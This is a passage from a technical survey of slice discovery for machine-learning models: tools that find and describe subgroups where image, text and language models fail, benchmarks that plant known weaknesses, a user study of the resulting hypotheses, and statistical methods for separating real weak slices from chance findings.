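A usable description must let someone gather new examples on which the model also fails. That person has seen neither the original images nor the model's errors, so the description alone has to identify the condition under which the model fails.

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), Gao, Ilharco and colleagues applied such a test to Domino's phrases and to phrases that people had found using the researchers' tool, AdaVision. The phrases concerned six kinds of object, including bananas, brooms and lemons. The researchers searched LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, for each phrase and checked the first 50 results that fitted it, counting a failure when a classifier named an object that was not in the picture. The table shows the average failure rates.

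| Images | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic phrase, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, with phrases completed by BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, with captions from the model OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Domino's phrases turned up more failures than the generic ones, but ViT-H/14 still got more than nine in ten of the matching images right. The averages leave out phrases that made no sense or did not mention the object, which made up 62% of the BERT phrases and 33% of the OFA captions. One BERT phrase was "a photo of setup by banana", and one OFA caption for a group of lemons was "three oranges and an apple on a white background".

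These descriptions can go wrong in several ways. The retrieval step always returns its best-scoring phrase, even for a group with nothing in common. BERT completes templates with words that are likely in text, which probably explains "a photo of promoter david lemon", since Lemon is also a surname. The clusters themselves may be poor, particularly when a model makes few errors. At Domino's usual setting of γ = 10, Gao and colleagues got slices without any errors, so they raised γ to 40. *FailureAtlas* (2025) attributes incoherent clusters to embeddings that mix several properties.

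A phrase can also describe the images well but omit the reason for the errors. "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" is clear, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched it. Caption models don't choose details based on their effect on the classifier, so a caption can mention the chair and leave out the detail that causes the errors.

The phrase should also be no broader than the weakness. Konforti and colleagues prefer small, uniform slices because a broad group such as blond men can contain separate failure modes, such as one for young men and another for men with rosy cheeks. If the model fails only on the young men, the weakness will appear smaller when the model is tested on new photos of blond men in general.

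### Letting a person and a language model propose topics

AdaVision starts with a topic the user enters, such as "stop sign", which the user can reword at any time as more results appear. CLIP retrieves matching images from LAION-5B, the tested model processes them, and the user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic. For the next search, AdaVision blends the embedding of the phrase with those of up to three earlier images, preferably ones on which the model was confidently wrong. Small classifiers trained on the user's marks rank likely failures first.

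AdaVision asks a language model, GPT-3, to suggest further topics, such as conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see. The prompt includes earlier topics with high failure rates as examples. The user decides which suggestions to test.

Forty people with training in machine learning tried AdaVision on image classifiers, a commercial object detector and a captioning model, with 15 to 20 minutes per round. With it, 28 found at least one topic with eight or ten failures, depending on the task, compared with 16 using a CLIP search that did not adapt to their marks. Participants found that the detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow, and that ViT-H/14 tended to predict "microwave" for a banana on a kitchen countertop.

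The images collected during a session exaggerate the failure rate because the search steers towards failures, so Gao and colleagues used only the phrase for the comparison with Domino. That comparison still favours AdaVision somewhat, since its users had searched the same image collection and one of the researchers ran the sessions for two of the six objects. But a separate check supports the phrases, as ViT-H/14 failed on 27% of held-out LAION images for AdaVision's topics and on 23% of matching images from Google Image Search.

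The method needs suitable images to search. LAION-5B contains many everyday scenes but is a poor source of medical or satellite images. CLIP also retrieves images less accurately when swapping the two things in a phrase would change its meaning, as in "a person standing in front of a car".

### Generating images for each combination of conditions

Some conditions are so rare that no collection contains enough examples. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) therefore generate the images in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. Their method, PromptAttack, starts from an operational design domain that experts have divided into dimensions. In a test of vehicle classifiers, the dimensions were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 possible combinations of values. PromptAttack writes a prompt for a combination, generates 16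 pictures of a minivan with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and records the median probability that the classifier assigns to each wrong class. The median limits the influence of a few badly drawn pictures.

The researchers tested only 1,230 of the combinations, using combinatorial testing to ensure that every combination of values for any three dimensions appears at least once. They may therefore miss a weakness that requires four particular values.

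One weakness Metzen and colleagues found was for "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". The classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowplows, although changing any one property by itself did not mislead it. They suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often in snowy forests than minivans are, and that a rear view would hide the plow anyway.

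Generated pictures can give the wrong failure rate. On the snowplow prompt, VGG16 was wrong for 25% of the pictures and ConvNeXt-B for only 1%. Metzen and colleagues then selected 16 real photos that matched the prompt. VGG16 labelled eight of them as snowplows and ConvNeXt-B six. Sixteen photos are too few for a precise rate, but they confirm that the condition causes errors in real images and suggest that the rate from generated pictures was much too low for ConvNeXt-B.

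The opposite error occurs if the generator draws an actual snowplow, because a classifier that recognises it will appear to be wrong. The choice of generator therefore matters. In a test with planted weaknesses, Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked much better than two newer versions, which followed the prompts less faithfully. PromptAttack also cannot find weaknesses that are hard to describe in a prompt, such as those involving a particular layout of objects, or weaknesses that affect people whom the generator cannot depict. Image generators also have weak slices, and *FailureAtlas* describes a search for them with tailored prompts.

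### Collecting every example that fits a criterion

If a dataset already contains relevant examples, an analyst can test a description without retrieving or generating new ones. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier for toxic comments. A developer notices a few harmless comments about Muslims that the classifier labelled as toxic, and suspects a general problem. A keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" misses related comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey.

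The SemSlicer tool turns the criterion "Muslim" into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every comment in the dataset. To save money, a large model can label a few comments as examples for a smaller model, which then labels the rest. The developer can also edit the question.

The resulting slice contains every comment that the language model marks as meeting the stated condition, whether or not the classifier labeled it correctly, so the developer can calculate the error rate for that condition and compare it with the rate on other comments. A cluster does not allow this comparison because it may leave out comments that fit its name.

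The answer still depends on how the language model applies the criterion. For example, the model may or may not count a comment about Turkish politics as related to Muslims, and that decision may change the error rate. Developers rarely define slices with such criteria by hand. Yang and colleagues examined 20 popular text projects on ZenoHub, a platform for sharing evaluation results, and found that almost all slices used existing labels or simple properties such as text length.

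### GH-ESD: testing hypotheses about individual objects

A detector may miss only one of several bicycles in a street scene. A description of the whole image does not show how that bicycle differs from the others. Separate tags for the bicycle also lose information, since "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" could mean that a person hides the bicycle or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues' method, GH-ESD, therefore tests full phrases on individual objects.

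1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists conditions under which a detector might miss an object or report one that is not there. One example is "bicycle lying on the ground".
2. A vision-language model describes marked regions in a sample of the images. A language model extracts recurring attributes from the descriptions and turns them into further hypotheses.
3. A smaller vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judges whether each marked object or error fits each hypothesis.
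4. A statistical test checks whether errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

Linking a phrase to a particular region is called grounding. In the third step, the model answers yes or no. GH-ESD applies softmax to the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" and uses the share for "yes", c, as the measure of fit.

The fourth step drops objects with c of 0.5 or less and sorts the rest. It moves a window along this list and fits a straight line to the errors in each window as a function of c. GH-ESD keeps the hypothesis if the slope in any window exceeds 0.2. "Dumpsters that look like trucks" passed, while "very distant cars" failed because the errors followed no consistent trend.

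Using the steepest window makes chance findings more likely. Suppose a window contains five objects with scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector fails only on the last. That one error produces a slope of 20, a hundred times the threshold. The test could also reject a real weakness. If a detector misses half of all stop signs in snow, regardless of the amount of snow, the line may be flat. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance threshold. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slope.

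### The GESD benchmark

To evaluate the method, Zhang and colleagues built GESD, a dataset of about 12,000 images of everyday objects, German streets and faces. They ran four object detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, and pooled the errors. Three experienced researchers studied these errors and defined 21 weak slices each for detection and segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to each slice.

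On the detection slices, an average of 73% of GH-ESD's ten best matches belonged to the expert-defined slice, compared with 63% for HiBug2, which combines tags. For segmentation, GH-ESD's average was 81%, and it found a match for every slice except surfboards on land. Most of its success in detection came from hypotheses based on the language model's general knowledge. It reached 62% with only those hypotheses and 21% with only the hypotheses derived from images.

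For detection, GH-ESD also returned far fewer slices than HiBug2, 102 compared with 3,666. About 74% of its slices matched an expert-defined one in meaning, compared with 36% for HiBug2. However, Gemini judged the matches and had also written many of GH-ESD's hypotheses. In the benchmark, the researchers also replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer. A real detector would make many errors there, which could produce more false findings.

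A high score does not guarantee a correct name. The table pairs some of the experts' slices with GH-ESD's best-matching phrase for each and shows how many of the ten best matches belonged to the slice.

| Task | Experts' description | GH-ESD's phrase | Correct members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Dumpster mistaken for a truck | Dumpsters or large bins that look like a truck | 10 of 10 |
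| Detection | Person in a car missed | Out of focus person | 9 of 10 |
| Segmentation | Outline of a partly hidden airplane too large | Airplanes with custom paint jobs | 9 of 10 |
| Segmentation | Apple logo mistaken for an apple | Partially occluded apple | 7 of 10 |

The phrase for dumpsters would probably pass the test with a stranger. A stranger using the second phrase would collect blurred pictures of people, most of whom might not be in cars. The score does not reflect this because it measures only whether the selected objects belong to the experts' slice, and people behind a car window may well look out of focus.

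## Tests of whether discovered groups match real weaknesses

A slice discovery method can miss a weak slice, or return a group on which the model does no worse than usual. These mistakes are hard to count for an ordinary model because nobody has a full list of its weak slices. Some researchers therefore train models to fail on chosen groups and check whether a method finds those groups. Others use a model with natural errors, ask people to describe the slices a method returns, and test the descriptions on more images.

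### Planting a weakness

Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 1,235 models to evaluate Domino. They started with datasets that already had labels for subclasses or attributes, then altered the data in one of three ways:

- For a rare slice, they reduced a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class.
- For a correlation slice, they selected examples so that the label correlated with another attribute, with a strength of 0.2 to 0.8, as collapsed lungs do with chest drains.
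- For a noisy-label slice, they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subclass.

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photos of objects and celebrities | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG (brain wave) recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The benchmark included only models with the required ten-point drop in accuracy. The main score was precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice. If a method returned several slices, only the best match counted. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, and no earlier method found more than 23%. Correlation slices make up 57% of the benchmark, so these totals mostly reflect one kind of weakness.

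Some of the misses may not be real failures, because a trained model can have weak slices that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding one. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated models by drawing predictions at random. For photos, the simulated model was right 40% of the time inside the planted slice and 75% outside it, with no pattern to the errors outside. Scores were often higher on simulated models, with an average precision-at-10 of 0.57 for photos, 0.70 for EEG recordings and 0.77 for X-rays. But the simulated weaknesses were probably also more severe than those of the trained models, which would make them easier to find.

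Precision-at-10 does not measure how much of the planted slice a method recovers. Plumb and colleagues point to examples in the Domino paper where the images returned for the planted slice "people with brown hair" showed women, and those returned for "people wearing glasses" showed men. All of these images belong to the planted slices, but a user could wrongly conclude from them that the model is biased by gender.

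### Counting every weakness

Plumb and colleagues built a benchmark, SpotCheck, to produce models whose weaknesses they knew completely. It generates pictures of simple shapes, and the model must tell whether a picture contains a square. Six to eight features vary, such as the colour of the square or the presence of text. A blindspot is a combination of five to seven of these features, for instance an orange striped square with text on a speckled background. The researchers gave every training picture in a blindspot the wrong label. The resulting models were right about 99% of the time outside the blindspots and almost never inside them.

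A returned group matches a blindspot if at least 80% of the group's images belong to the blindspot. The blindspot counts as found if its matching groups together contain at least 80% of its images. The discovery rate is the share of a model's blindspots that a method finds.

The researchers repeated the test on photos from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The models had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted blindspots were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". A smaller test used animal photos from OpenImages, and the blindspots were kinds of bird. Both tests used lower thresholds because finding blindspots in photos is harder. The table gives average discovery rates, including those of Barlow, which divides the data with a decision tree.

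| Method | Synthetic pictures | COCO photos | Bird photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

On the synthetic pictures, 2% to 9% of the returned groups matched no blindspot. This low rate is limited evidence that the methods avoid false findings, because these models made hardly any errors outside their blindspots that a method could have mistaken for a pattern. The researchers could not calculate the rate on COCO, because those models might also have had natural weaknesses.

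Discovery rates generally fell on photos too when models had several blindspots, and on the synthetic pictures the share of false findings also rose. This scoring penalizes methods that merge blindspots. If a model has two blindspots of 100 images each and a method puts all 200 images into one group, every image in the group is a weak example, but the method is scored as finding neither blindspot because only half of the group belongs to each one.

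Plumb and colleagues checked how the images from missed blindspots had been grouped. For PlaneSpot, 57% were in groups that merged several blindspots, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. In PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for eight of the ten models where merging was worst, a person could easily see the blindspots as separate areas, so the clustering algorithm had merged blindspots that the embedding had separated.

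### Why planted weaknesses may be easier to find

Natural weaknesses seldom arise because every training example of some kind has the wrong label. Plumb and colleagues tried milder ways of planting weaknesses, or blindspots, in models trained on 50 sets of synthetic pictures. When they flipped labels in the blindspots with a probability of 50%, the models learned all the intended blindspots in 36 cases. This happened in only five cases with a probability of 30%, and never when they left the blindspot pictures out of the training data. They chose to mislabel every blindspot picture because that worked reliably, but the models' accuracy was then nearly 0% inside the blindspots and 99% outside them. A natural weakness may be a drop from 90% to 75%, with errors scattered through the rest of the data.

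Tuning on 20 models with known blindspots also improves the scores. Spotlight's discovery rate on these models ranged from 0.48 to 0.88, depending on its minimum weight.

Which method performs best depends on the benchmark. When Yu and colleagues ran Spotlight, Domino, PlaneSpot and their own method on the public version of Domino's benchmark, PlaneSpot came last for every kind of slice. Its precision-at-10 was 18% for rare slices (against 53% for Domino), 26% for correlation slices (against 36%) and 29% for noisy labels (against 52%). Plumb and colleagues say that each model in Domino's benchmark has only one planted weakness, which may explain the result. On COCO, Domino also did better than PlaneSpot when a model had a single broad blindspot, but worse when it had several. Domino's discovery rate on the synthetic pictures also depended on the embedding, rising from 0.64 to 0.80 when the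 researchers replaced CLIP's embedding with the tested model's own.

Yu and colleagues' more basic objection is that planted slices come from existing metadata. A benchmark built this way can reward a method only for finding patterns that somebody has already labelled.

### Testing what people conclude

Researchers can check a description on new images without a list of true weaknesses, as Gao and colleagues did for Domino's phrases. Plumb and colleagues informally tested a classifier that recognises tench, a freshwater fish, in this way. Earlier work had suggested that the classifier relied on the hands of people holding the fish, so it should do badly on tench without people. They collected 40 photos from Google Images for each of three conditions, and the classifier recognised all 40 tench held by people, 39 in nets and 35 under water. The description "tench without people" was therefore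 probably too broad, although only five errors support the narrower description "underwater".

Johnson and colleagues, including Plumb, turned this idea into a controlled study. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on COCO without planting any errors and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they also drew four random groups for each kind from the photos in which the model had missed the object. This gave 60 slices, 20 from each source.

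The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning or computer vision. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they first saw general examples of the object, then a grid of 20 photos with the model's errors outlined in red. They wrote one description of the group where the model underperformed, selected the photos that matched it and rated how hard the description was to write. Three people described each slice, and the study collected 180 descriptions in total.

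To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photos of the object by how well they matched the description. They went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that did match, without knowing which method the hypothesis came from or how the model had performed on the photos. They found at least 15 matching photos for 136 hypotheses and excluded the other 44. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy on the matching photos was more than 20 percentage points below accuracy on a comparison sample of the same object.

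| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Average number of photos fitting the description, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over randomly chosen errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. Participants found both methods' slices easier to describe than the random groups. Even so, about half of the hypotheses based on PlaneSpot's slices were wrong, as were a quarter of those based on Domino's. Domino did better than PlaneSpot in the user study, the reverse of their order in Plumb and colleagues' benchmark, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

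The percentages depend heavily on which photos are used for comparison. CLIP tends to pick photos with a clear view of the object. The model found broccoli in 88% of the 100 photos that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58% of all broccoli photos. The researchers therefore used such typical photos as the comparison sample in the main analysis. They also tried comparing the matching photos with all photos of the object. A third version kept that comparison but ranked photos by how much better they fitted the full description than the object's name alone. This found more matching photos, but also harder ones.

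| Source of the slices | Main analysis | Compared with all photos of the object | Different ranking, compared with all photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

The three sources rank in the same order each time, so the evidence that Domino helps is fairly strong. Estimates of how often it leads people to a correct conclusion are much less certain, ranging from 53% to 89%.

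### Coherent slices without a weakness

Descriptions that fitted more of the 20 photos were not correct more often, which suggests that coherence is not a good sign of a real weakness. Among the hypotheses for Domino's and PlaneSpot's slices, the rank correlation between the number of fitting photos and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08, where 0 means no tendency to rise together and 1 means that the two always do. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two methods. With only about 85 hypotheses, the study cannot rule out a modest relationship, but it does rule out a strong one.

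In the earlier example of missed stop signs in snow, suppose the detector finds 90% of the stop signs in a test set, and also 90% of the 500 signs photographed in snow. Snow makes no difference, but the detector still misses 50 snowy signs. An algorithm that looks for similar images with high error can return 20 of these 50 as a slice. Anyone who looks at the slice will see 20 missed signs, all in snow, and conclude that the detector has trouble with snow, but it would again find 90% of the signs in new snowy photos.

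Now suppose the detector finds only 60% of the snowy signs and misses 200. The algorithm could still return the same 20 photos. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by studying the slice, because they differ in how many snowy signs the detector found, 450 in the first case and 300 in the second. Adding some of these to the slice would help only if hits and misses appeared in their true proportions, which ranking groups by error does not ensure.

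Johnson and colleagues therefore think the misleading slices result from what the algorithms are designed to do. They suggest tools that let users check a hypothesis immediately and that look for counterexamples, such as snowy signs that the detector did detect. Several participants similarly said they would have liked to see how the model did on more than 20 photos. For text, Yang and colleagues also treat slice discovery as a source of hypotheses, and they present their own tool, SemSlicer, as a way to validate them.

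Participants also disagreed about what the slices showed. For 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three people gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza". For 45%, two agreed and one did not, and for 30% all three differed. The researchers counted agreement generously, treating two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators did.

Some of this disagreement may come from the instructions. In a pilot study, people often described a slice as a union of two groups, for instance giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. In the main study, participants had to choose one group. If a method has merged two weaknesses, two people could correctly name different ones.

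### Limits of the user study and later work

Students looking at everyday photos may not represent radiologists or automotive engineers, who know which differences matter in their field. The study tested two discovery methods and one small classifier with a mid-2010s design, so its percentages cannot be applied to newer detectors or to methods that start from written conditions. It also showed every slice as a fixed grid of 20 photos, whereas an analyst at work could explore further.

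The researchers' method of checking hypotheses has two weaknesses. They took the matching photos from the same test set that the algorithms had searched, so a sample could include errors from the slice itself, which would make a hypothesis look more accurate than it was. They also had to exclude hypotheses with fewer than 15 matching photos. The excluded hypotheses are likely to cover the rarest conditions, which a safety engineer may care about most.

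Later evaluations have not always tested whether users' conclusions are correct. Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners to compare HiBug2 with its predecessor, HiBug, on an image classifier for bear species. All four preferred HiBug2 for its slice coherence, range of attributes, useful results and overall experience. The researchers did not collect hypotheses from the practitioners and test them on new images, so the study does not show whether either tool led users to real weaknesses. In 2026, Konforti and colleagues still evaluated CB-SLICE mainly by how well it recovered known groups.

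The expert-defined slices of the GESD benchmark are closer to practice, but they depend on which images are in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues warn that statistical analysis may miss a failure mode that has too few examples in the evaluation data. If a test set contains three pedestrians in wheelchairs and the detector misses two, neither a discovery method nor an expert can tell from those three whether the detector is weak on pedestrians in wheelchairs.

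## Separating real weak slices from chance findings

Small slices have noisy error rates, and a search picks out the highest ones. Because of this selection effect, the measured error rate of the top-ranked slice tends to exceed its true error rate.

### How bad the worst of many slices looks

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 20% on every kind of input, and an analyst measures it on 100 separate slices of 50 examples each. The average slice has 10 errors, but the number varies by chance. If X is the number of errors in one slice, the expected number in the worst of m slices is

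E[max] = Σ [1 − (1 − P(X ≥ k))^m], summed over k from 1 to 50

Each term is the probability that at least one slice has k or more errors. For 100 slices, the sum is 17.5 errors, an error rate of 35%.

| Number of slices | Expected error rate of the worst slice |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 40% |

On 50 new examples from the worst slice, the expected error rate is 20% again. A developer who had retrained the model in the meantime could easily mistake this drop for an effect of the retraining.

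Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, used the same set-up of 100 groups of 50 with an accuracy of 80%. They found that six common measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups, such as the gap between the best and the worst, all exaggerated the differences. To correct for this, they take the variance of the groups' error rates and subtract the average squared standard error, which is the variance that chance alone would produce. In the example this is 0.2 × 0.8/50 = 0.0032, or a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. If the observed variance is close to that, there is little reason to think that any group is weak. On census data, an income model's ability to recognise high earners seemed to differ by race and by age, but after the correction they could no longer rule out chance as the explanation.

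### Measuring again on a holdout set

The most direct remedy is to measure a slice again on a holdout set. The analyst must set this data aside before the search, and fix the slice's definition and the pass mark before looking at the holdout results. Siegl and colleagues did this for SubROC by splitting each dataset into four parts, for training, search, significance testing and evaluation. In the unweighted search, which favours small slices, only one of the 25 top-ranked slices across five datasets passed the significance test.

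A holdout set gives an unbiased error rate for one slice, but selection bias returns when an analyst tests many slices and picks out those that pass. If 20 candidates are tested and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, one will pass on average even if none is weak. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) considers a stricter rule that accepts a finding only if it passes a 5% test on both halves of the data. This cuts the chance of a false finding to 0.25% per test, but over 25 tests the chance of at least one false finding is still about 6%. Splitting the data also reduces power, the probability of detecting a real effect. In the paper's example, power is 99% for a test on all the data and 87% for a test on half of it, and the chance of passing on both halves is 76%.

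### Permutation tests and the false discovery rate

A permutation test measures how often chance would produce a slice as bad as the one observed. The analyst keeps the slice's membership fixed and shuffles the errors among all examples. For a single slice there is a formula, so no actual shuffling is necessary. If the dataset has n examples and E errors, the probability that a slice of m examples receives a errors is

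P(A′ = a) = C(m, a) · C(n − m, E − a) / C(n, E)

where C(m, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from m. The p-value is the probability that A′ is at least as large as the number of errors observed. In the example above, with 5,000 examples and 1,000 errors, a slice with 18 errors out of 50 has a p-value of about 0.006.

That would be convincing for a slice chosen in advance. Among 100 slices, however, at least one will look this bad in nearly half of all datasets. To allow for this, the analyst can shuffle the errors across the dataset, recalculate every slice's result and record the worst one. After thousands of repetitions, the adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles whose worst slice was at least as bad as the observed one. This also accounts for overlap between slices, because each slice keeps the same members in every shuffle.

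Other corrections work on the list of p-values. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of slices, so with 100 slices and a level of 5%, a slice needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less. This limits the chance of even one false report, but it misses many real weaknesses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported slices that are false. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

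p₍k₎ ≤ (k/m) · q

and reports the first k slices. With 100 slices and a limit q of 10%, a slice with a p-value of 0.001 can pass alone. The slice with a p-value of 0.006 can pass only if at least five others also have low p-values, for instance if all six are at or below 0.006.

The number m must include every slice that the search evaluated on the same data, not just the top-ranked ones. In a search through 1.3 million rules, if only one slice passed, it would need a p-value below one in ten million. On a holdout set, m is only the number of candidates the analyst tests there, which is a strong reason to combine the two methods. The basic procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways. Siegl and colleagues used the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which is valid however the slices overlap but is about five times as strict for 100 slices.

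Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They tested 58 groups defined by race, gender and age for false positive rates more than five percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. They required a stricter guarantee before declaring a group adequately treated, because wrongly clearing a group does more harm than wrongly flagging one.

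The test used to compute the p-values affects how many weak groups an audit finds. In simulations for *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), a newer test combined with Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the truly affected groups than the usual t-test, especially when the data were skewed. Losses such as log loss are often skewed too, because a few confident mistakes receive very large penalties.

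### Testing slices one after another

Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but Slice Finder tests slices during its search and stops when it has found enough. For each slice, Chung and colleagues compute Welch's t statistic,

t = (ψ_S − ψ_R) / √(σ_S²/|S| + σ_R²/|R|)

which uses the same average losses and variances as the effect size but, unlike it, grows with the number of examples. To limit false reports, they use alpha-investing, a method that Foster and Stine introduced in *Alpha-Investing* (2008). It starts with a budget W, called wealth, and spends part of it on each test. Test j has a significance level α_j of at most W/(1 + W). Afterwards the wealth changes as follows:

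W(j) = W(j−1) + ω, if the slice passes

W(j) = W(j−1) − α_j/(1 − α_j), if it fails

Each success adds a reward ω that can be used for later tests. The procedure controls the expected number of false reports divided by the expected number of all reports. This criterion is weaker than the false discovery rate, which is the expected ratio of false reports to all reports.

Slice Finder risks all its wealth on every test. With a wealth of 0.05, it tests the first slice at a level of 0.048. If that slice passes and adds ω = 0.05 to the wealth, the next level is 0.091. If a slice fails, the wealth drops to zero and no later slice can pass. Chung and colleagues consider this aggressive policy suitable because Slice Finder first tests large slices with large effects, which are the most likely to be real. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* describes more cautious policies.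 One keeps a fixed fraction of the wealth in each test. If that fraction is 90%, 35% of the wealth is left after ten failures in a row. Another policy risks less on slices with few examples.

The guarantee requires each test to keep its false-positive rate within the stated level, regardless of what happened before. Slice Finder probably violates this, because its slices overlap and it tests only those whose measured effect size already reaches the threshold on the same data. If the losses inside and outside a slice have equal variances and the rest of the data is much larger, the t-statistic is about φ√|S|, where φ is the effect size and |S| is the number of examples in the slice. At a threshold of 0.4, every tested slice with 20 or more examples therefore has a p-value below 0.05, so a test at that level removes none of the slices of this size that reached the threshold by chance.

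### Confidence intervals for small slices

The usual 95% confidence interval for an error rate p̂ measured on n examples is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). If a detector finds all of ten wheelchair users, this gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the detector could never miss one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small test sets and found that such intervals are too narrow. Even with 100 examples, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which runs between

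[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), it works well with as few as three observations. For no misses among ten wheelchair users, it runs from 0% to 28%. For two misses among three, it runs from 21% to 94%.

The formula treats the examples as independent, so the interval is too narrow if the 50 pedestrians in a slice come from a few seconds of the same video. It also doesn't account for the slice having been selected for its high error rate. For the slice with 18 errors out of 50, the interval is 24% to 50%, which excludes the true rate of 20%. About 5 in 100 such intervals miss the true rate, and a search for the worst slice tends to pick one of them. Calculating the interval on holdout data avoids this selection problem. Researchers who look for patients harmed by a treatment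 face the same problem. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) repeatedly resamples the trial data to correct the estimated effect for the optimistic bias from selection.

### An audit with decoys

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combined shuffling with a holdout set in a procedure they call JANUS. The auditor starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as "the question is long", and splits the examples into a discovery half and a holdout half. For each property, JANUS calculates the difference in error rate between examples with and without it. It then creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no values among the examples. For a threshold τ, it estimates the share of false selections as

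(L/K) · D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

Here L is the number of real properties and K is the number of decoys. R(τ) and D(τ) are the numbers of real properties and decoys whose difference is at least τ in either direction. JANUS uses the lowest threshold τ at which this estimate is no more than 10%. It confirms a selected property if the difference on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least ten points.

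The researchers tested a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 160 questions that they had constructed. Each asked for a renewal code hidden in a set of linked tables, and the model answered 102 correctly. In half of the questions, getting from a project to its code took three lookups instead of one. JANUS confirmed six patterns, listed here with the differences in percentage points:

| Property | Errors with it | Errors without it | Difference, discovery | Difference, holdout |
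| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | 67 | 48 |
| Three lookups, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | 55 | 42 |
| Three lookups, indirect question, confusingly similar rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | 44 | 34 |
| Three lookups, confusingly similar rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | 27 | 42 |
| Three lookups, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | 27 | 30 |
| Needed rows near the end of their tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

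The first five rows describe the same weakness. In several cases the model stopped partway and returned the vendor's identifier instead of the renewal code. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 200 different splits of the same answers, JANUS confirmed the three-lookup property every time and the other five properties in 132 to 198 splits each.

They also used samples from two public benchmarks. The model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 56 of 115 on LongBench v2, which uses long documents. None of the 7 properties tested on MuSiQue or the 41 on LongBench v2 passed even the discovery step. Standard permutation tests also confirmed none, with or without a correction for multiple testing.

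SliceLine, which ranks rules by size and error rate, still returned slices with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2. The 93% slice combined shorter documents, high word overlap between question and document, and few named entities. In a separate analysis of the same answers, the density of named entities was the only one of 34 properties to beat the decoy threshold, and its difference fell from 36 points in the discovery half to 5 in the holdout half. JANUS did not test the three-part rule, so the rule could still describe a real weakness, but a 93% error rate found by searching is not enough to show that it does.

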